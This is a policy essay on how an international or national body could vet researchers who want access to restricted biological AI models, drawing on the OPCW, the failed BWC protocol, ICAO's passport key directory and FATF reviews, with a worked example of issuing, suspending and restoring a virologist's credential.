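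Suppose the chikungunya project's lead scientist had applied openly to an international host, sending his passport, a letter from the institute and the grant application. The host should first warn him that a credential will not give him access to Claude. Anthropic excludes some regions because local law can force companies there to share data or cooperate with intelligence services (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025), and his honesty does not change that law. He decides to continue because other developers may accept the credential.

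The reviewer confirms that the researcher works at the institute and has published on chikungunya for years. The disease has no licensed treatment, so the medical purpose is believable. The institute describes the research as defensive in its letter, but none of this establishes what the altered viruses are for.

Anthropic's records, if it agreed to share them, would be of limited help. They could show that someone submitted the grant application through a disguised connection, but the platform had dozens of users and did not keep their messages, so that person might have been an assistant or a colleague. If it was the applicant, he broke the company's rules to use a product not sold in his region, but so did people doing harmless work. Evading the restriction is therefore poor evidence on its own that he wants to make a weapon, though the host should ask him about it and weigh his answer.

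A sincere applicant could be working for a weapons programme without knowing it. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. The applicant's intentions may therefore be the wrong thing to ask about. The reviewer would learn more by asking who pays for the project, who decides what happens to the altered viruses, whether anyone outside the military oversees the work and whether the applicant is free to publish it.

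Suppose the answers are incomplete, and a foreign government then tells the host in confidence that the institute is part of a weapons programme but will not show its evidence. The host cannot fairly treat this claim as proof, but it would be reckless to ignore it. The host can avoid the dilemma here by refusing access for the experiments on grounds it can state openly: they could make a virus more dangerous, and nobody independent of the institute oversees them. It then offers the researcher a narrower credential for designing a vaccine without enhancing the virus, through an API with the model's usual safeguards in place.

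The applicant appeals and sends a revised plan that describes the mutations as removing functions from the virus. The change could be real, but Anthropic found that later documents from the actual project also stressed loss of function, and it did not take the new wording as reassurance. Someone on the appeal panel therefore needs to understand the biology well enough to compare the experiments in the two plans. The panel interviews him by video. It also reads the confidential tip but gives it little weight because it cannot see the source. It upholds the refusal if the experiments are the same, but should grant the wider credential if he has dropped the dangerous ones and a collaborator abroad can confirm this.

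Either decision could be wrong. A refusal might delay a vaccine for a disease that mainly affects poorer countries, while an approval might help a programme the scientist knows nothing about. He could also ignore a refusal and go back to the reseller. The host controls only the official route to the models, so how well its refusals protect the public would depend on how well developers can detect people who use other routes.

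### Minimum safeguards for appeals

The host should tell a refused applicant which part of the application failed and what evidence would change the decision. Citing "security concerns" would not be enough. When the host relies on secret information, the second Kadi judgment offers a workable standard. The applicant gets at least a summary, and an independent reviewer sees the full evidence. Some governments will refuse these terms, and the host should then leave their information out of its decision. A government convinced that the applicant is dangerous can still forbid its own companies to serve them and defend the ban in its own courts.

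The host can refuse a possible weapons scientist on weaker evidence than a court would demand of the EU, because it would only withhold a tool, while the sanctions committee takes away someone's money and freedom to travel. The host need not prove that anyone means harm. For the most dangerous work, it can require applicants to show that their projects are properly overseen and refuse those who fail to, as long as it says that this is the reason.

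The people who hear appeals should not depend for their jobs on the official who made the first decision. They should serve a single fixed term, with a budget that the head of the host organization cannot cut. A lone Ombudsperson would not be enough, because the earlier estimate was about 500 appeals a year, and the UN committee decided 102 cases in roughly 14 years. The CCF's 2,586 requests in 2024 are closer in volume, so a standing panel with its own staff, including biologists, seems more suitable.

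Time limits should fit the length of a research project. Waiting nine months, the CCF's limit for deletion requests, could use up most of a one-year grant. Limits of 30 days for a difficult application and 60 for an appeal would be demanding but reasonable. An emergency suspension should get a first review within about a week because it takes away access that someone already relies on.

The host also has to decide what happens when it misses a deadline. In the UN procedure, if no one acts on a recommendation to remove someone, the name comes off after 60 days. A host could not safely grant access to a model of pathogen genomes by default in this way. But if a missed deadline counted as refusal, an overworked office could reject people without reviewing their applications. When a decision is overdue, the application should go straight to the appeal panel, and the applicant should meanwhile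 get whatever lower level of access she has already qualified for.

Besides storing applicants' data securely, the host should let them see and correct their files, apart from narrow exceptions that the panel can check. It should delete passport scans once it has confirmed an applicant's identity, and tell developers only whether a credential is valid and what it covers. When the panel reverses a decision, every developer that received the original must be told and must confirm that it has updated its records. Otherwise a researcher could win her appeal and still be denied access, as al-Araibi remained in prison after INTERPOL cancelled his notice.

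The applicant's own government should have no veto over an approval or an appeal, and no right to see the file. The Ombudsperson's practice is a poor model on this last point. In one 2024 case, Malanjum's office sent his report to the petitioner's state of nationality, which may make sense when that state has to lift the sanctions. Sharing an exiled virologist's file with her government could reveal where she works and what she is studying to the people she fled. The host should ask each applicant before contacting her government. If she refuses and explains why, it should accept other evidence, such as a police certificate from the country where she now lives or references from colleagues there.

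## Creating a new treaty body

A new treaty could include everything the existing candidates lack, including a mandate to vet researchers, an independent appeal panel and decisions by majority vote, but creating one would take a long time. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and verifies that countries destroy their chemical weapons, opened 13 years after governments told their diplomats to start drafting its treaty. Countries nearly created a similar organization for biological weapons in 2001, but the United States rejected it.

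### How long the chemical weapons treaty took

A treaty body starts with a negotiating mandate, in which governments agree on what the talks should produce. Once diplomats finish the text, countries sign it to show that they intend to join. The treaty binds them only after they and enough other countries have ratified it, which usually requires a vote in parliament.

| Step | What happened | Time taken |
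|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A working group in Geneva studied a ban from 1980 and got permission to draft one in 1984 | 4 years |
| Text | Negotiators finished in September 1992 | 8 years |
| Signature | 130 countries signed in Paris in January 1993 | 4 months |
| Ratification | Hungary became the 65th country to ratify, the number required, in October 1996 | 3 years 9 months |
| Entry into force | The treaty took effect on 29 April 1997, after a fixed wait of 180 days | 6 months |
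| First inspections | Inspectors started work in June 1997 | About a month |

The last step was quick because the signatories had set up a Preparatory Commission in The Hague in 1993. It hired and trained inspectors while parliaments were still debating the treaty. By 1998 the OPCW had 491 posts (Pearson 1999, *The Emerging Protocol*).

The OPCW's members were less prepared. Pearson notes that 35 of the 121 countries that had joined by the end of 1998 had not yet sent in their first declarations, and that the United States still had not declared its industrial sites a year later. In 2001 a shortage of money forced the OPCW to cut its inspections, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The Harvard Sussex Program's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001) reports that the OPCW also kept 30 posts empty and cancelled a meeting of the commission that settles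 disputes about leaked secrets. A vetting body short of money might well cancel meetings of its appeal panel first, since refused applicants have no vote on the budget.

A vetting treaty could be completed more quickly than the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention was negotiated mostly during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory until 1987. A vetting treaty would need a shorter text and could take effect with perhaps 20 ratifications instead of 65. If governments agreed on a mandate in 2027, negotiated for two years and ratified within 18 months, it could enter into force in 2031, compared with 2040 at the convention's pace.

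### Budget, staff and votes

The OPCW now has 193 members and about 500 staff. Its 2026 budget is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). It plans 210 industrial inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. Thirty-two members are behind on their contributions. The budget also includes €1.8 million for computer and building security, some of it needed because demonstrators forced their way into the headquarters in December 2021.

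A separate body for vetting would be far smaller, but it would need its own director, lawyers, auditors, accountants and guards. Such posts made up 74 of the 208 (36%) in Pearson's staffing plan for a biological weapons organization. The earlier caseload estimate for vetting was about 25 people, including reviewers, appeals staff and round-the-clock cover. With the same proportion of support staff, the total would be about 40 people, costing €8 million a year at €200,000 each, compared with about €5 million inside an existing organization. The €8 million may be a little high because the €200,000 already covers some overheads, though small organizations tend to need proportionally more support staff than large ones.

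Each OPCW member has one vote in the organization's yearly conference. A simple majority settles procedural questions. On matters of substance, members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the chair waits 24 hours and then calls a vote, which passes with a two-thirds majority; abstentions don't count. A 41-member Executive Council supervises the work between conferences and needs the support of two-thirds of all its members to decide matters of substance.

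In June 2018, members used the two-thirds rule to let the OPCW identify who had used chemical weapons, despite Russia's strong opposition. Until then, according to UN News (2018), the OPCW could say only whether such weapons had been used. The UN and the OPCW had set up a joint team in August 2015 to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria, but the team needed the Security Council's approval to continue. Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017, The Trench reports, after the team blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

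The United Kingdom and its allies then took the question to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. They requested a special session in a letter of 29 May, and more than 64 countries had approved the request by early June, according to *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018). On 27 June, members rejected five amendments and passed the British proposal by 82 votes to 24. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that China, India, Iran and Russia voted against it. SIPRI reports that another 26 countries abstained. If they had all voted no, the proposal's share of the vote would have fallen from 77% to 62%, below the two-thirds it needed to pass.

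In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, Kalamanov (2018) expressed Russia's "categorical disagreement" and accused the sponsors of politicising the organization. A Russian envoy questioned whether the OPCW had a future, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* (2018). However, Russia stayed in the OPCW. The organization's new investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, even though the Syrian government of the time refused to let them into the country.

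With this voting rule, a vetting body's members could add a background check or a new class of models even if several large countries objected. Outvoted governments could do less damage than Syria did, because a researcher can submit her own passport and papers without her government's help. But a majority couldn't make an American company accept the credential unless the United States had joined.

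### The biological weapons organization that failed in 2001

In 1994 the BWC's members set up an Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding protocol that would strengthen the treaty. The group met from 1995 and worked by consensus. By 2001 it had a 343-page draft full of disputed passages in brackets. The group's chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, replaced this draft with a 218-page compromise.

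The protocol would have created an Organization for the Prohibition of Bacteriological (Biological) and Toxin Weapons, whose founding article appears in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group* (1999). Governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, and the organization would have visited some of them and investigated suspected violations. Pearson, who supported the protocol, expected a staff of about 200 and a budget of about $30 million a year, roughly half what the OPCW cost at the time. He allowed for 70 inspectors, about 100 visits a year and between 1,400 and 7,000 declarations. The organization would have had no role in approving individual scientists.

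On 25 July 2001, the third day of what the negotiators hoped would be their last session, the American ambassador said that no change to the text could make it acceptable. Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, gave several reasons:

- Inspectors would not find cheats. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing. Governments would declare an almost random selection, inspectors would visit a random sample of that, and most visits would take place in the countries least likely to have a weapons programme.
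- A body large enough to visit every declared site regularly would need more staff with rare skills than any government was willing to consider.
- Visits could expose commercial secrets and American work on defences against biological weapons. A company that used its right to hide things from inspectors might look guilty.
- Some delegations wanted to abolish existing export controls once the protocol took effect.
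- The Senate was unlikely to approve the text.

Mahley also thought that the negotiators should not have copied the chemical weapons treaty. Chemical weapons ingredients come from a limited number of recognizable factories, while almost any sizeable biology laboratory could be put to hostile use. In 2010 he was still calling the chemical treaty an "albatross" around the neck of the talks, according to Dando and Whitby (2025).

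More than 50 of the 55 or so countries taking part had spoken in favour of finishing the protocol talks on the basis of Tóth's text, according to *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*. Australia replied to Mahley that the text already let countries protect secrets by limiting what inspectors saw. Brazil said that no disarmament treaty could be foolproof. Iran complained that the United States could have saved everyone years of work by objecting to the whole idea earlier. The journal's editors responded to the charge that inspectors would miss things. They argued that inspections were meant to make a government less confident that it could hide a weapons programme, which did not require finding every laboratory.

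James Leonard, a former American ambassador, told Congress that the protocol was clearly imperfect but that completing it would make the United States safer (introduction to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, Mahley, 2001). In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, the British academics Pearson, Dando and Sims called the American decision to reject it "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments".

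None of this changed the outcome. The negotiators could not agree on a report of the session, because the United States refused to accept one that named it or mentioned "one delegation". They gave up in the early hours of 18 August. The talks had cost $2.9 million in 2000 alone, according to SIPRI. The talks might have failed even without the American statement, since the dispute over export controls was still open. The other countries could have signed a protocol among themselves, but Japan, which liked the text, considered American participation essential.

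Mahley's main objection is weaker against vetting, because researchers who want access apply for it and the host doesn't have to find every laboratory. It still applies to secret programmes, whose members can avoid the host by using an unrestricted model. His concern about secrets is at least as serious for vetting, because reviewers would read unpublished research plans that an inspector walking through a factory would never see. The supporters' answer about deterrence works less well for vetting, because a researcher the host approves by mistake gets the model's help immediately.

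### Working before the treaty is in force

The nuclear test ban shows how much an organization can do before its treaty takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, but it takes effect only when all 44 named countries have ratified it. Thirty years later, it still lacks ratification by nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate voted against it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

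In November 1996, the countries that had signed created a Preparatory Commission without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. The commission has headquarters in Vienna, a permanent staff and a budget of more than $100 million a year. It runs over 300 stations and laboratories that detect shock waves, underwater sound and radioactive particles, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. It can't inspect a suspected test site, because countries agreed to accept inspectors only once the treaty is in force.

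This arrangement would suit vetting unusually well. A preparatory office could check a researcher's identity, university and project with her permission, and sign contracts with the developers, without any new power over states. Its host country could give it legal status and protect its files, as Austria has done for the test ban commission. The office could not require governments to hand over criminal records or to tell their developers to accept its credentials until the treaty took effect.

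The virologist in Paraguay could therefore have a credential within perhaps two years of the signing. But the office that issued it could remain provisional for decades, and any signatory could stop funding the office. The test ban commission has survived under these conditions partly because governments want its earthquake and radiation data whatever happens to the test ban treaty. A vetting office would have to become useful to developers as quickly as the commission became useful to governments.

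The ratification rule also affects whether and when a treaty takes effect. The test ban treaty required ratification by 44 named countries so that nobody would be bound while a rival stayed out, but this gave each of the 44 a veto. The chemical treaty needed any 65 countries, and the United States ratified only four days before it took effect, when staying out would have meant having no say in the new organization. A vetting treaty should probably use the chemical treaty's rule, because it might never take effect if it required the United States to ratify. The risk is that it could then take effect without the United States, the country that matters most.

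### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) report in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* that this had gone no further than exploratory discussion by March 2026. They think AI could help analysts search satellite images, scientific papers and governments' declarations for anything odd. But the data are incomplete, peaceful and hostile research often look the same, and the BWC has no institution or procedure for judging a suspicious result or letting the accused country contest it.

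The proposal covers what governments do and does not vet researchers. A program that searches scientific papers could still flag a named virologist's work. Her work would then be treated as evidence against her country, even though she had not applied for anything, and she might never find out.

The proposal that comes closest to vetting people covers AI researchers rather than researchers seeking access to biological AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) builds on a 2025 draft treaty that would halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants such a halt. He lists 28 ways governments could find out whether anyone is breaking it. Inspectors could interview AI researchers, review their plans before they start, monitor their work computers and sit permanently inside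 companies, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. He also includes lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

These checks would apply to people who build AI, a group that Scher estimates at thousands or tens of thousands. That is similar to the 20,000 applicants assumed for vetting, but the checks would be far too intrusive for someone who only wants to design a vaccine. Scher's full-time auditors could still be useful in biology, to confirm that a developer blocks users whose credentials have been revoked.

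Other recent initiatives do not involve vetting either. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, to coordinate AI rules and help poorer countries use the technology. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) does recommend that developers check who uses their riskiest biological models. It notes that no binding system exists for verifying such access, but it divides the work among companies, laboratories and regulators and does not propose an international body.

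### Alternatives to a universal treaty

Governments could also set up a vetting body without asking every country to join a treaty. The start dates in the table are estimates.

| Route | Who would be bound | Earliest start | Who would stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty | Countries that ratify, and developers under their laws | 2031, or about 2029 for a preparatory office | Probably the United States |
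| Agreement among countries that host developers | Those countries and their developers | One to two years | Probably China; most applicants' governments would have no vote |
| General Assembly resolution | No government or company | One to two years | No country formally, but any could ignore it |
| Security Council resolution | All UN members | Under a year, if no permanent member vetoes it | No country formally |

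The Australia Group is a precedent for an agreement among a few states. After UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that Iraq was using chemical weapons, 15 countries met in June 1985 to coordinate their export controls. Members agree, without a treaty, on lists of sensitive chemicals, pathogens and equipment, and each applies the lists through its own export laws. Smith and colleagues point out that many countries outside the group now use its lists too.

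A similar group for AI might include the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Canada. Its great advantage over the other routes is that US law could require OpenAI and Anthropic to honour a shared credential. The US government could also treat the credential as an export licence, so that an order like the one in June 2026 would not automatically cut off credential holders. The US government may find this easier to accept than a treaty, because it could join without a Senate vote and would have more influence over the rules.

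The group's weakness is that it leaves out many countries and developers. China would probably either not be invited or not accept American terms, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights of strong models. Specialised biological tools are even more widespread. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 of them in 76 countries. The survey covered 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5% of those judged potentially dangerous were fully open. A few governments could control access to the best general models, but they could do much less to control access to these tools.

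The group would also lose most of the neutrality that makes an international host attractive. The Paraguayan virologist could apply, but her government would have no say in the criteria, and countries that already resent the Australia Group would see it as another club of rich exporters. Mahley heard one delegation demand in 2001 that members dissolve all such groups once the protocol took effect. The founders could reduce the resentment by giving some board seats to countries without large AI companies. Any country could join later if it accepted the rules.

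A UN General Assembly resolution would include all member states but would not legally bind them. Governments called for the UN's scientific panel on AI in September 2024 and created it 11 months later, which is fast by UN standards, but the panel can only write reports. The Assembly could set up a vetting office in much the same way and pay for it from the UN budget. Developers could ignore the credentials it issued, so it would mainly be useful as a pilot for companies that wanted to take part.

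The Security Council can bind every country and act quickly. In September 2003, President George W. Bush asked it to require countries to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, and it did so in April 2004 with Resolution 1540. Trump's proposal for the BWC, by contrast, had produced only discussion after six months. A resolution on AI could require governments to make their developers check who uses dangerous biological models, and could name an organization to do the checking.

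Compliance would be uneven. By 2022, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted the first report that Resolution 1540 requires, but only 38 had submitted a plan for carrying out the resolution, according to Smith and colleagues. The veto is a more serious problem. The United States, Russia and China would all have to accept the resolution creating the office, and if its mandate needed renewing, any of them could close it by vetoing the renewal, as Russia did with the investigation in Syria. The Council should therefore set up any such office without an expiry date.

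### Can a treaty keep up with the models?

OpenAI took about six months to put a new model in GPT-Rosalind's top tier. At that rate, the tier would go through about 26 models in the 13 years that the OPCW took to open. Even on the optimistic schedule, with a treaty in force by 2031, a list of restricted models drafted in 2027 would be obsolete before any official could apply it.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that it could set up the organization, the appeal panel and the funding rules, which can all stay the same for decades, and leave the criteria to a technical board. The treaty would then not need to mention any model. The 2018 vote supports this argument. Because the OPCW already existed, its members could give it an important new task four weeks after someone asked. If the biological weapons organization had opened after 2001, governments could now assign vetting to its staff of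 biologists, who would already have secure files and a budget.

The OPCW's experience with updating its lists of chemicals is less encouraging. Under a shortcut in its treaty, a change takes effect if nobody objects within 90 days, and an objection sends it to a vote. After someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in March 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed in October that members add the type of nerve agent involved. Members agreed in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the proposal. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would have replaced its top biology model three times in that period.

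A technical board for vetting would need more freedom than this. It should be able to restrict a model on the day of its release, and governments could overrule it afterwards by a two-thirds vote. Negotiators might resist giving it that much power, as they have in the BWC talks, but the board would only decide which models need a credential and what evidence is enough to get one. If it made a mistake, researchers would face unnecessary paperwork for a few months or a model would have weak protection until the board corrected itself.

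A technical board could not repair a mistake in the treaty's basic design. The drafters might assume, for example, that dangerous models will stay on developers' own computers, where developers can require a credential for access. If models that anyone can download become just as capable, the body will have little left to protect, and governments may want it to screen DNA orders or inspect laboratories instead. Amending the treaty would be slow. Under the chemical treaty, for instance, a single negative vote defeats an amendment. The drafters should therefore define the body's purpose broadly, as preventing the misuse of biological tools, and let a two-thirds majority give it new tasks.

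The preparatory office could test the design by vetting a few thousand researchers, publishing its mistakes and giving the results to governments still deciding whether to ratify. The test would be worth running only if OpenAI, Anthropic or another developer with a restricted model had agreed in writing to accept the office's credentials, so governments should get that agreement before they open negotiations.

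## Dividing the work between international and national bodies

Institutions within each country can do most of the vetting. A university in Asunción can confirm a virologist's employment more easily than an office in Geneva can, and her government already holds any criminal record she has. An international organization is more useful for work that crosses borders. It can set common criteria, help developers recognize genuine credentials from any country, tell them when a credential is revoked, and check whether each country vets people properly. Governments already divide passport work in much this way.

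### Who should do each task

| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set the criteria | An international technical board | If each country set its own, researchers could apply wherever the rules were weakest |
| Confirm identity and affiliation | The university or other employer | It already knows its staff |
| Check background and purpose | A national authority, with the employer's help | Police records are in the country, and officials can phone a colleague in the local language |
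| Decide | The national authority, or an approved university for lower-risk models | Whoever has read the file is best placed to judge it |
| Issue the credential | The body that decided, in a common format | Developers need to support only one format |
| Renew or revoke | The issuer, with an international directory that informs developers | The issuer knows when a project ends, but cannot contact every developer itself |
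| Hear appeals | A national reviewer, then an international panel | Most mistakes are simple to correct locally, but a government may have refused someone for political reasons |

Deciding who gets access is the hardest task to assign. If governments decide, the system loses some of the neutrality that makes an international host attractive, because officials may favour or punish applicants for political reasons. But national officials, like those who clear nuclear workers, can consult security files that governments would probably not send abroad. An international panel that only corrected unfair refusals would have far less work than one that made every decision.

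Some governments already vet scientists. In the United States, the FBI checks everyone who wants to work with the pathogens and toxins on a federal list, and the British Foreign Office clears many foreign researchers before they join projects in sensitive fields. Feldman and colleagues note that American biosecurity rules have more often relied on institutions than on federal vetting of every researcher. Universities could reasonably vet researchers for access to lower-risk models, with developers still monitoring use.

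The technical board would also have to notice when a credential is no longer needed for a model. Anthropic's Fable 5 at first blocked many ordinary biology questions, but an update in August 2026 cut those mistaken blocks by about 85%, according to Hindustan Times. Researchers whose questions are no longer blocked have less reason to apply for a credential.

### How countries recognise each other's passports

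An electronic passport has a chip that holds the owner's details and photograph. The issuing government adds a digital signature, a code calculated from those details with a secret number called a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if a forger has changed one letter of the name. A border officer therefore needs a reliable copy of the public key of every country whose citizens arrive.

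A total of 107 governments and organizations share keys through a directory maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Exchanging keys in pairs would require 5,671 separate exchanges. *Ten years of safe travel worldwide* (2026), from Bundesdruckerei, the German company that ran the system until this year, describes pairwise exchange as complex and error-prone. Participants upload their keys, download everyone else's and post lists of keys that border officers should no longer trust. The directory does not store travellers' personal information, according to Airways' *ICAO launches new border verification system* (2026).

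An impostor who planted a false key could make forged passports look genuine, so ICAO is careful about accepting new keys. In 2025 it held 24 sessions to import countries' main keys, and for 13 of them a representative brought the key to Montreal, according to ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026). The directory had no unplanned downtime that year and answered every request within a second.

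The directory had 107 participants at the end of 2025, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran, the UN and the European Union. Participants join by sending a notice under a memorandum of understanding, as ICAO's *How to Participate* explains, so nobody has to negotiate a treaty. Rivals can probably share the directory because it commits them to so little. American border officers can use it to confirm that Iran issued a passport and can still turn the traveller away.

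The directory is also cheap, at about $1.9 million a year, well under half the estimate for vetting 20,000 researchers centrally. Each participant pays $15,900 to join and $18,421.85 for 2026, according to ICAO's *PKD Fee Schedule 2026* (2026). ICAO's own costs are $771,400 of the total, which would pay for three or four people at the €200,000 per post assumed earlier. The total also includes the fees of a contractor, Netrust, which now runs the computers. A board drawn from the participating countries supervises the service.

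Since 2021 ICAO has also let companies use the directory's data in their own products under a pilot scheme, which included 50 companies at the end of 2025. AI developers could check research credentials under similar agreements. In January 2022 ICAO began distributing keys for vaccination and test certificates as well, so a directory like this can handle more than one kind of document. Those certificates were for travellers, though, and a virologist's access to an AI model has nothing to do with aviation, so ICAO's members would probably want another organization to run a directory for research credentials.

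Passport revocation would need the most changes. Cancelling a signing key through the lists in ICAO's directory removes the proof that any passport signed with that key is genuine. Governments report individual lost passports to INTERPOL instead. A vetting directory would have to cancel one researcher's credential within hours without affecting her colleagues' credentials.

A valid signature also shows only who issued a document. If a government gave a research credential to someone it had never checked, every developer would still find the signature valid.

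### Reviewing the countries that do the vetting

Banks had a similar problem, since a bank in one country might rely on checks that a bank in another country had done badly. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, sets the international standards for the "know your customer" checks that Feldman and colleagues borrowed. It reviews whether governments have the right laws and whether those laws work in practice, but it has no treaty and does not check any bank's customers itself.

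FATF began its fifth round of reviews in 2024. The current procedures (FATF, 2022, last amended in June 2026) set a six-year cycle. FATF says earlier rounds lasted ten years on average. Countries with old reviews, high risks or large financial sectors go first. After its review, each country has three years to correct its faults, and FATF may criticise it publicly if it fails to. FATF also reviews rich countries. It adopted a report on Canada in June (FATF, 2026), and one on the United States followed in October.

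FATF can put a country with serious faults on its "grey list". Uganda's financial intelligence authority describes the steps (FIA, 2025). The country gets a year under observation, and if it doesn't do enough, FATF drafts an action plan with it. Its leaders commit to the plan, FATF lists the country, and officials report regularly on progress. FATF members remove the country by consensus after a successful visit. At the end of October 2026 they removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, which left 18 countries and territories on the list, according to Minfin's *FATF виключила Монако та ще три країни із «сірого списку»* (2026).

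Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on a separate black list. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against the first two and to require closer checks on business with Myanmar. These requests are legally binding only where national law makes them so. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) advises American banks to use the lists when assessing risk but to look to American law for their legal duties. FATF does not want banks to apply stricter checks to every customer linked to a grey-listed country.

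Countries take the lists seriously because a listing can make foreign banks more cautious and payments slower. A country that gets off one list may keep facing these problems if it remains on another. The EU still has Monaco, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo on its own list of high-risk countries, so European banks continue to check transactions with them more closely. Researchers could have the same trouble if each AI company kept a private list of countries whose credentials it distrusted.

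The main criticism is that the system is hardest on poor countries. FATF's president said in October that 84% of the results assessed in the world's least developed countries were rated as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. AML Intelligence, a trade publication, points out that countries with weaker administrations make up a disproportionate share of the grey list. The few officials who could fix the problems also have to write the progress reports, which takes time away from reform. FATF has responded by agreeing to tailor its assessments for such countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

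National vetting offices would need more frequent reviews than FATF's, since a country could issue bad credentials for years before being reviewed. If 60 countries issued credentials and an international team reviewed each one every three years, with each review taking 20 weeks of staff time, the team would need ten people. That is only eight fewer than the 18 who could vet 20,000 researchers centrally. But if applications rose to 200,000, central vetting would need 181 people, while the review team would still have 20 countries to review each year, though it would read larger samples of files and might need a few more staff.

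### How little the Resolution 1540 committee can verify

FATF's standards are voluntary, but Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 to keep terrorists from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, binds every UN member. It requires governments to secure weapons-related materials and control their export. Its definition of these materials includes technology on a country's own control list, so a government could arguably bring a dangerous biological AI model under the resolution by adding the model to its list.

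A committee of the Council's 15 members follows up with help from a small group of experts. The experts read governments' reports, look up published laws and fill in a standard table for each country, which includes an entry on reliability checks for people who handle biological materials. A government can satisfy the experts by citing a law, because the committee has no power to enter a laboratory and see whether anyone carries out the checks. The committee visits countries only when they invite it, and it does not investigate or punish violations.

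If the Council passed a similar resolution on AI, governments would still need something like FATF's reviews to find out which countries were really vetting researchers.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose Paraguay opens a small vetting office in its science ministry. An international team approves the office, and the new directory lists its public key. The virologist applies to use a restricted model of hantavirus genomes through an API.

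Her university confirms her post. An official in Asunción checks her passport, searches the national records, reads her grant documents and phones a colleague in Buenos Aires who knows the project. This takes about 12 hours of work, in Spanish. The official approves the project for one year and signs a credential that lists its number, the type of model and work it covers, and its expiry date. The credential also contains a public key, and the matching private key stays on the virologist's phone. Her passport scan and research plan stay in Asunción.

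When the researcher opens an account, the developer's software uses Paraguay's key from the directory to check the official's signature. It then sends her phone a random number to sign with the private key, which shows that she holds the credential itself, not a copy of someone else's. Finally, it checks the directory's list of suspended and revoked credentials. These checks take seconds. The developer separately confirms that its own country's law allows it to serve her.

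Eight months later, the developer notices that someone has used her account to ask how a hantavirus could spread more easily between people. It suspends the account and reports the queries to Asunción and to the directory's duty officer, who adds the credential's number to the suspension list. Other developers download the list every hour, so they block her soon afterwards. They don't learn why, because the list contains only numbers. They download the whole list instead of checking one credential at a time so that the directory can't track which models each researcher uses.

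The virologist explains that a doctoral student used her laptop to prepare a seminar on a published paper. Officials in Asunción believe her but revoke the credential because she let someone else use it. A second Paraguayan reviewer upholds the revocation, and the virologist takes the case to the international panel. A biologist on the panel compares the developer's logs with the paper and finds that the questions match. The panel decides that a warning would have been enough and asks Paraguay to restore the credential. Paraguay does so, and the directory removes the number from its list. By the time every developer confirms that it has updated its records, the virologist has lost about two months of work.

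When it joined, Paraguay would have to agree that the panel's decisions were final. If Paraguay ignored a decision, the international body could issue the virologist a replacement credential itself.

### Where the scheme could break down

A careless or dishonest government could sign credentials for anyone who asked. Reviewers could check for this by reading a random sample of its files. If 2% of the credentials had gone to people who should have failed, a sample of 100 files would have an 87% chance of including at least one. But a government with a secret weapons programme would prepare those files carefully, so reviewers might not recognise them. Reviewers could also submit applications from invented people, which would catch laziness but probably not a government that made improper approvals only for its own weapons scientists.

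If reviewers found a problem with one country's vetting, the international body could require another country's authority to sign each of the first country's new credentials as well. This would roughly double the checking and delay honest applicants, and the first country's government would probably complain that it violated Article X of the BWC. Deleting the first country's key from the directory would be much harsher, since every researcher with one of its credentials would lose access. The body should do that only if someone had stolen the key or the government was selling credentials. Researchers would also have to apply in the country where they work, so they could not choose the laxest office.

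A government could abuse its power by refusing a scientist who had published outbreak figures it wanted to hide. That refusal would be a sign of retaliation, although Feldman and colleagues suggest that an institution's refusal to sponsor someone is a sign of risk. The scientist would need a way to apply directly to the international body. If 2% of 20,000 applicants used that route and each file took 12 hours, the work would occupy three people and cost about €600,000 a year. The route would also attract people whose governments had refused them for good reasons, and those governments might not share the evidence. A successful applicant could still lose her job for applying to the international body directly.

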